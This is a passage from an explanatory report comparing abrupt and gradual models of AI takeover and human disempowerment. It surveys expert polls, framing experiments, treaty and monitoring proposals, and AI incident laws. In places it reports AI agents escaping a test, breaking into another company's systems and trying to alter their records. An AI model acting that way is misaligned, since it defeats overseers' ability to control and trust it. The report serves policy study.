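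With newer systems, the human role is often in dispute. In 2025 ProPublica reported that a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used a language model to pick contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes got its value badly wrong. The department cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, but nobody outside the department knows how much the list influenced those decisions. The programmer said that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output.

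In 2024, +972 Magazine cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers are right, a person formally approved each strike but had almost no time to question the system's choice of target.

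### How to tell delegation from lost influence

The number of decisions people hand to AI doesn't show whether they are using a good tool or losing control. How often they overrule it is a somewhat better measure, but still ambiguous. Polish staff might have accepted nearly every result because the system was nearly always right, or because they had no time to check.

Planting errors among an AI's recommendations would show whether the people who approve them still exercise judgement. Suppose two benefits offices each accept 99% of an AI's recommendations. An auditor adds 100 wrong ones to each office's work and corrects any that staff miss before they affect anyone. Staff at the first office catch 90, and staff at the second catch 10. Both offices delegate the same amount, but staff judgement has much more effect on the outcome at the first.

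The auditor should also switch the AI off for a few weeks and see whether the office can still do its work, as the Norwegian trial did with 13 doctors. An office could pass the other test and fail this one if its staff were good at spotting mistakes but too few to handle the cases themselves.

Where AI is far better than people at a task, nobody could catch its subtler errors, and people might die if it were switched off. People could still influence what it is used for, as a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination. One sign of that influence is that the results change when people change their instructions. For example, a parliament could order a tax office to give poor families longer to pay their debts, then ask the families a year later whether they had been given the extra time.

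## Surveys and framing experiments: what people expect and notice

Surveys can show what informed people expect about losing control to AI and what the public has noticed so far, but not whether it will happen. The answers depend heavily on the exact question.

### Which scenario researchers expect

The survey that comes closest to comparing the two models was published in 2021, before ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had happened. Seventy-five answered.

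| Scenario | Closest model |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Abrupt |
| Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Some of both |
| AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual |
| AI makes a war between people much worse | Neither |
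| People deliberately misuse AI | Neither |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed about which scenarios were most likely, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6.

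About 69% said they now found the single hostile system less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Clarke and co-authors warned that these respondents may still believe in a fast takeoff but have come to think that something else would go wrong first.

Newer surveys often combine outcomes that the two models separate. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median was 25%, but people who gave the same estimate could have had very different futures in mind. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not have counted a future in which people deliberately gave power to a successor species that shared many of their values.

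AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, since they ask about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the third survey, half of the respondents gave this a probability of 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing and reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. For comparing the two models, the bigger problem is that the question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each one was.

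### How fast they expect progress to be

Researchers in the same series of surveys also answered questions about an intelligence explosion. One was how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years of the point when machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median researcher gave a 20% chance to explosive growth two years after that point, and answers to such questions have stayed fairly stable over the years.

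This answer is hard to use because the question asks about a period that starts only once machines can do every task better than people, including plumbing. An intelligence explosion needs only AI that can do AI research, so it could be over before that period begins.

METR (2025) avoided this problem in a small pilot survey. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting, how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR told them to assume that AI already did better than people on month-long research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so observing this would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about speed.

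Confirming that AI progress is fast would not settle what it leads to. METR also asked about the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and unprecedented changes in world energy use. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that progress became ten times as fast. With only 18 participants, these numbers are fragile, but the disagreement concerns the weakest step in the abrupt model, the step from better software to greater power.

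Expectations also seem to depend on where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

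The people interviewed offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out false, and a PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked ridicule. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress, while company researchers mentioned that strong believers often leave academia to work at companies. These explanations are probably all partly true, which makes it hard to know whose opinion to discount. The divide is also only partial. One company researcher complained that people imagine self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day. To him, it already seemed to be happening and to be "much more gradual".

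Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute had published the results. This was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part, but the institute had also found that forecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Experts who underestimate progress may also underestimate the chance of an explosion, although steady progress can exceed a forecast without speeding up.

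### Loss of control without a catastrophe

One recent survey did include the gradual model as a possible answer. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American security specialists between April and July 2026, most of them current or former government officials. When asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 39% included "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems", which tied for third. Deliberate misuse by adversaries came first, with 72%.

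The specialists' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or higher. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than ten million people before 2050. Many of them therefore seem to expect a loss of control that doesn't kill millions.

They may have had the gradual model in mind. Some wrote that human oversight could slowly erode, and one worried about not knowing "what human skills atrophied". But "outside human control" could also cover a group of agents that escapes from a test and is caught a few days later, as in the Hugging Face incident, which would be a much smaller claim.

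The median respondent expected superintelligence about five years after AI reached human level, which would be slow for an intelligence explosion. Twenty people thought superintelligence would never come. Respondents were also split on whether there would be reliable warning signs before human-level AI, with 5% very confident, 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

These findings don't represent security officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, so people already interested in AI risk were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work.

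The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel is broader, and in May and June 2026 it asked about slow and rapid progress separately. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

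| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts think speed is dangerous, mainly because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the question counts only deaths. If everyone lived comfortably in 2100 but nobody could change anything important, the question would resolve as "no catastrophe".

Another question to the panel comes a little closer to the gradual model. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But the question leaves out the case in which elections continue and matter less each time.

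Surveys about human abilities address gradual change more directly. In 2025 Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reported that a majority of the experts it canvassed expected "deep and meaningful" or "dramatic" change in people's native capacities and behaviour by 2035, as people adapted to AI. The survey measured how much change the experts expected, not whether they thought people could reverse it.

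### What the public fears

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether more use of AI would make people better or worse at several things. For thinking creatively, 53% said worse and 16% said better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

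Fewer people said they feared extinction. In mid-2025, about four in ten Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

These polls can't show that the public believes the gradual model more than the abrupt one. Pew asked people what they expected, while the other two polls measured what concerned them. Someone can be very concerned about an event they think has a 2% chance, or expect people to become less creative and hardly mind. None of the polls included a question about whether humanity as a whole might lose its influence over governments and companies, which is the central claim of the gradual model.

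The public may worry a lot about AI and still think it less likely to cause a disaster than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public, experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The public said 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

### Do stories of doom distract people?

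Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026) made this argument in September in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centres and AI in war. If these critics are right, warnings about an abrupt loss of control make a gradual one harder to notice.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less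 concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have a fixed number of front pages and sitting days. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage.

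Campaigners want to know whether warnings of extinction get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings haven't led to lasting action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't picture themselves being affected. They tested messages to check whether concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and report that it does.

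Events have since complicated their argument. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon published a post about resigning from Anthropic, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of extinction. The risk of extinction can evidently get people's attention, but Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it can keep it, and a few weeks of panic are too short a period to test that.

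No well-known experiment has compared people's reactions to a sudden AI scenario and a gradual one. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but the two stories would need the same ending. The sudden story usually ends with everyone dead and the gradual one with everyone comfortable, so if the sudden story caused more alarm, the ending alone might explain the difference.

### Frozen lakes and boiling frogs

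The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. In 2025 Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and co-authors showed people one of two graphs about the same warming in a fictional town. One graph gave the average winter temperature for each year, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen. People then rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.6 among those who saw temperatures and 7.5 among those who saw the lake graph. Across the main experiments, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move someone with an average rating above about 66% of the others.

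The lake graph seems to work by creating an illusion. People saw a sudden break between the years when the lake froze and the years when it didn't, even though the climate had changed steadily.

The same thing could happen with AI. News about AI is full of yes-or-no events, such as the first victory over a Go champion, so steady progress may look more abrupt than it is. The handover of work to AI usually appears as a smooth curve, such as the share of code that AI writes, so it may look less important than it is. A yearly yes-or-no report on whether a tax office could still collect taxes for a month without AI might alarm people more than a graph of how many cases AI handled.

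The comparison has limits. Participants saw decades of change in one picture, while people who live through a change see it one day at a time. Nobody chose the temperature at which a lake freezes, but somebody would have to choose a month rather than a week for the tax office test, and could pick whichever made the better headline. The experiments also measured how large a change seemed, not whether anyone acted on it.

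People often explain inaction over slow change with the false story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in a pot that heats up slowly until it dies. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog tried to escape as the water warmed, while one whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. Modern biologists agree that a frog will try to leave when the water becomes uncomfortable. A frog dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly injured to jump out.

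But people get used to slow change. In a 2019 study of more than two billion Twitter posts, Frances Moore and co-authors found that people judged whether the weather was unusual mainly by what they remembered from two to eight years earlier. After a few years of unusual temperatures, people mentioned them less, but the temperatures still put them in a bad mood.

Memory can also disappear when one generation replaces another. In a 2005 study of fishermen in the Gulf of California, the oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The youngest named fewer because they had never seen the others.

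The boiling frog is a poor analogy for gradual disempowerment, because people could notice the danger and still be unable to agree on who should stop it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer mainly that stopping it would be hard, given the influence of the companies that profit from it.

The Pew results suggest that people have already noticed some loss of ability, or at least expect it. They are less likely to notice a loss if they never had the ability themselves. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day can't tell whether her unaided judgement has got worse, and by the time she is senior, the colleagues who could have told her will have retired. Measuring unaided work now would give her a baseline.

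## What believers in each model propose

A typical remedy for a gradual loss of control is to test every year how well doctors work without AI. These tests cost little but help only if somebody keeps running them for decades. People who expect an abrupt loss of control want governments to take much bigger measures before anything has gone wrong.

### Why the abrupt model calls for early action

If people might not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence, the remedy has to be in place before that failure happens. MIRI adds that nobody can predict the point of no return, so a government that planned to stop just short of it wouldn't know when to stop. Even clear evidence of danger might not be enough, because by the time it appeared, much of the economy could depend on the most advanced systems, and shutting them down would be very expensive.

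Preparation may also take longer than an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. AI could speed up some defences, but not all. It might help design both a virus and a vaccine, for example, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

It is easier to stop people from building a dangerous AI than to control one that already exists. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to watch everyone who might run a copy.

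### An international halt

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its policy research compares four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. MIRI finds only one acceptable, which is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt. To create this switch, governments would find out who is developing advanced AI, track AI chips, confine the work to a few monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. The switch could also help in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and flood the internet with traffic, so MIRI hopes that people who don't fear extinction will support it too.

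Four MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty for the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead it. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

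The treaty bans training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations, requires approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At realistic speeds, 16 of those chips would need roughly two to five years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit.

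Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, in a little over four years, $10^{22}$ calculations, which the treaty allows without permission, would be enough to do what now takes $10^{24}$. A single discovery can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by bringing roughly two years' worth of such progress at once. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help show whether countries were keeping to the ban.

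The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under international supervision. Some AI companies hope to solve alignment faster by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues call this a gamble, because an AI capable enough to solve alignment may not be safe.

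Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but in 2025 they saw no political will for it. Political will has grown a little since then. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations for a slower, more coordinated approach, but said the urgency required practical solutions.

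The treaty was supposed to stop development before AI could automate much of AI research, because AI that can do this research could find more efficient algorithms without a large new training run. But AI now does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with little supervision. A treaty that mainly controls training may therefore already be too weak, and a stricter one would also have to control how people use existing models.

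### Visibility, pacing and emergency plans

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies and to prepare measures they can use if progress accelerates sharply. They don't call for a halt now.

Companies would report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. Some figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, would show whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Others, such as how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers, would help estimate the returns to research effort. Governments could also require outsiders to test a system before the company uses it internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations.

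One way to control the pace is to limit how much AI may improve in a given period. Suppose the limit were one doubling of software quality every three months. In the earlier example of an explosion, the first two doublings take 4.5 and 3.4 months, so the limit wouldn't affect them. It would lengthen the third from 2.6 months to three, and the tenth from about 12 days to three months. Somebody would have to measure software quality well enough to enforce the limit, though, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the measurement.

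For emergencies, Chan and colleagues suggest arrangements with data centres to pause particular research jobs, isolated networks for testing automated researchers, and war games. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

These plans would disrupt far less than a halt if no explosion comes, but their weakness is timing. Chan and colleagues want governments to activate the measures as evidence emerges, but don't say which figure should trigger which measure. If a response takes a year, calculations by Li and colleagues suggest that it may have to begin before AI research is fully automated. A government would then have to act on a forecast, which the reporting was meant to avoid.

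### Remedies for a fast but smooth takeoff

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that safety researchers should choose their work partly by how abrupt they expect takeoff to be. In an abrupt takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who are already worried will do most of the research. In a smoother one, many of the faults of powerful systems appear first in weaker ones. AI is already important to the economy by then, and companies assign large teams to those faults. The people who worried early should therefore look for problems that companies won't solve on their own.

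One critic replied that companies mainly fix the faults their customers can see. A Facebook user whose feed contains only agreeable opinions sees nothing wrong with it. If a company trains a system until people stop complaining, the remaining faults will be the ones people don't notice. Shlegeris answered that people would notice slight misalignment in systems they used every day, and that small disasters would make the larger danger more obvious. Another commenter observed that adding researchers doesn't always speed up the research. If takeoff lasts five years and the research takes six no matter how many people join, it will finish too late.

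Events since then partly support both sides. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of small disaster Shlegeris had in mind, and politicians are now paying attention. But the agents' attempt to alter their records is closer to what the critic feared. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that the warnings so far are enough and that governments shouldn't wait for another.

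A smooth takeoff also provides the best argument for releasing AI in small steps. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to start soon and go slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post from the same year by two outsiders who didn't fully agree with him, sets out the case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

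According to this argument, time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly, regulators can respond to products that exist, and the public can get used to them. Waiting could make takeoff more abrupt. If chips pile up while nobody trains larger models, the next project can use them all at once and jump far ahead. The number of companies might also grow, making it harder for them to agree to slow down later.

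A commenter guessed that rushing AI development now would leave people six fewer months before takeoff but three more months during it. On those numbers, rushing is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that it was worth ten, at least for alignment research. A third objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

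The argument also assumes that the leading companies would slow down together once a test showed a system was dangerous. That may be its weakest assumption, since each would lose business to any rival that kept going. Companies also now use their strongest research systems internally before releasing them, so if the fastest progress happens during that period, the public may learn little from a gradual release.

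### Keeping people influential

In the gradual model, a treaty on training runs would at most delay the loss of control, because the AI that weakens people's position could be safe, legal and popular. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, the first of which is measurement. They want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could also measure how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of what people read or watch comes from AI. In politics, they could use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

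The second kind of remedy limits AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, and tax AI-generated income to fund human work in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. A country that limited AI on its own might also lose ground to countries that had given up more human control.

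The third kind of proposal aims to give people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative forms of democracy, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed, and a rule that AI must produce work people can understand. The last of these is close to what Winner wanted from technology in general.

The fourth kind is basic research into how a society of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests, which Kulveit and colleagues call system-wide alignment. They think it could draw on ecology and institutional economics as well as AI research. They admit that nobody has yet described convincingly how people would keep real influence in a society full of very capable AI. Until someone does, it is hard to say what these measures should achieve together.

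For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh proposes central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency procedures. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. The network and the central body would work together.

Suppose an electricity regulator notices more AI-assisted attacks on the grid, a bank regulator notices that trading programs react badly to power cuts, and a media regulator finds that fake emergency warnings spread faster than real ones. Each problem might be tolerable alone, but together they mean that one blackout could cause a market crash while nobody believes the official advice. If the regulators shared their data, they would see this danger, but someone would still need the authority to act on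 it, and Kasirzadeh says little about who that would be.

### Income, ownership and media

Proposals to replace lost wages also differ in how much power they leave people. Government payments can shrink when budgets are tight. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help with a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

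If people owned shares in AI companies directly, a governor couldn't cancel their income with a veto. They could vote at shareholder meetings, although a few hundred votes among billions would carry little weight. Ownership would have to be widespread before the collapse in wages that some economists' models predict, because people without wages can't buy shares. Shareholders would still need the state to protect their property.

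In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. They also discuss rules that would make AI companies negotiate with publishers, which currently can't bargain as a group. The tax could keep reporters employed, but a newspaper that depended on it would have a financial interest in the companies it was supposed to investigate.

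### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept neither model in full. They expect AI to spread slowly, because businesses have to reorganise before they can make good use of it, as factories did with electricity. They also expect people to stay in control, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They worry more about inequality, job losses and a weakened press, which they consider very serious but unlikely to end civilization.

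They therefore oppose restricting who can have powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build it, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a single weakness could also affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s.

They propose resilience instead, which means making society better at limiting damage and recovering from it. For example, better spam filters and security training do more to stop fraudulent emails than an AI that refuses to write persuasive messages, since the AI can't tell a fraudster from a marketing department. They also recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and support for the press and for workers. These measures would be useful even if their proponents are wrong about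 AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They say hospitals, schools and power companies should use that time to find and fix their weaknesses, but concede that governments have done little of this. This work requires many agencies to cooperate for years, while a restriction may need only one presidential order.

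The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control, because the agents got into another company's systems before anyone had judged them fit for important work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have stopped the agents whatever their goals. That is a fair answer for agents of this ability, but it is much less reassuring for a system that finds new weaknesses faster than people can repair them.

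### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger for action | Who acts | What they measure | What counts as success | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | None; start now | The US and China, then other states | Chips, training runs and research | Nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe | A secret project succeeds, or training becomes too cheap to police |
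| Visibility and pacing | Signs that AI research is accelerating | Governments, auditors and AI companies | AI's share of research and the pace of progress | People can still supervise each advance | The signs come too late, or governments abuse their powers |
| Gradual release | Each new model | AI companies | Faults and effects in public use | Safety research keeps up with ability | Faults stay hidden, or companies won't slow down |
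| Protecting human influence | Evidence that people are losing influence | Governments and citizens | AI's share of decisions, spending and media | People can still change what institutions do | Countries and firms that use more AI win |
| Linked sector monitors | Damage close to a critical level | Sector regulators and a central body | Damage in each sector and how it spreads | Society recovers from each shock | Nobody knows the critical level |
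| Resilience | None; start now | Governments, businesses and public services | Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and how fast AI spreads | Accidents and attacks do limited harm | Governments don't pay for it, or AI outruns the defences |

### Laws about incidents

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

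Both laws fit the abrupt model better than the gradual one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm to one person in each of 10,000 separate incidents would not meet that definition. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk consists mostly of such cases, at least until the final collapse.

Even for an abrupt loss of control, the laws have gaps. Chan and colleagues say that reporting rules, including these two, either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. SB 53 does require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but a company could comply without stating how much of its research is done by AI. The deadlines also suit today's pace of progress. If software quality doubled every 12 days, a report filed on the fifteenth day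 would describe systems that the company had already replaced with ones more than twice as good. New York's 72-hour deadline would be much more useful at that pace.

### Laws about repeated exposure

Other laws deal with harm that builds up through use, but they mostly protect children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts feeds that choose posts for minors based on their past behaviour, unless a parent agrees. Technology companies challenged it, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand. New York passed a similar law in 2024, but it takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Australia went further and, since December 10, 2025, has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts.

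Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that it is time for a break. New York has required a similar reminder for users of all ages since November 2025, though without the advice to take a break.

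These rules address harm that a product can do even when no single use of it is harmful. But the three-hour reminder only counts time in one sitting, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening never triggers it, despite spending 730 hours a year with the chatbot. Australia's age limit avoids this problem by reducing exposure, but it only covers people under 16, and the gradual model is about ministries and companies, which adults run.

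Slow harm is also harder to regulate because its cause is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with cars. After a crash, investigators can often find the faulty part, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, so regulators cannot identify a comparable defect.

### Slow harms that these laws would miss

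Suppose a tax office gives AI more of its cases every year until none of its staff can handle a difficult one. Nobody is hurt and the office isn't an AI developer, so it would have nothing to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The same is true of a hospital whose younger doctors have never worked without AI, or a parliament whose members approve bills they can't understand. Statistics do show a fall in workers' share of national income, but no law requires a government to respond when that share drops to a certain level.

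The European Union's AI Act comes closer, requiring that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the results, override them, and stay aware of the temptation to trust them too much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules by more than a year. The rules apply to each system separately, so an office could meet them for each of 40 systems and still be unable to work if it had to switch them all off.

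A broader rule could be modeled on bank stress tests. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required large banks to show on paper that they could survive a hypothetical recession, and banks that do badly may have to hold more capital. A similar law could require public bodies to show every year that they could do their essential work for a month without AI. An office that failed would have to train or hire people, even if its service was better than ever.

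## Where the responses conflict, and the dispute over handover

A government that took both models seriously might try to adopt all of these proposals. Some combine easily, since an AI company can report on its research while a tax office practises working without AI. But measures against one danger sometimes increase the other, and the two models support opposite conclusions about how long to wait.

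### Central control and concentrated power

A sudden takeover is easier to prevent if only a few organisations can build the most powerful AI. But those organisations, and the officials who license them, then have power over everyone else. A country that depends on two suppliers for its courts, schools and tax offices can't easily replace either of them.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the instincts behind this conflict. People who expect AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution want all of humanity to share the technology. People who think AI might be able to destroy the world within three years are horrified that companies are building it at full speed.

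Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead over rivals to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this is effectively the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. This slightly overstates the similarity, since a company that uses its lead to improve safety does reduce the risk of a takeover. But the lead gives the company the same power over everyone else whatever its motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises the story that supports such plans, in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders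 can protect people from it.

Power over AI is already concentrated, even without a licensing law. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) points out that training a new version of a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can hardly get access to the best systems. A licensing law could increase this concentration by keeping new competitors out, or reduce the problem by attaching conditions to the licences.

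An international halt would prevent anyone from ruling with a superintelligence, but it would still concentrate power by giving inspectors broad authority over chips and research. If the halt ended with a single supervised project, whoever supervised it would become extremely powerful, so a halt may only postpone the problem.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would make central control more legitimate, though the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions. It might also be slow. Ireland's citizens' assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum took place 18 months later. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, software becomes about 500 times better in 17 months.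 An assembly would therefore have to agree on rules before an explosion started.

### Guarding against AI with AI

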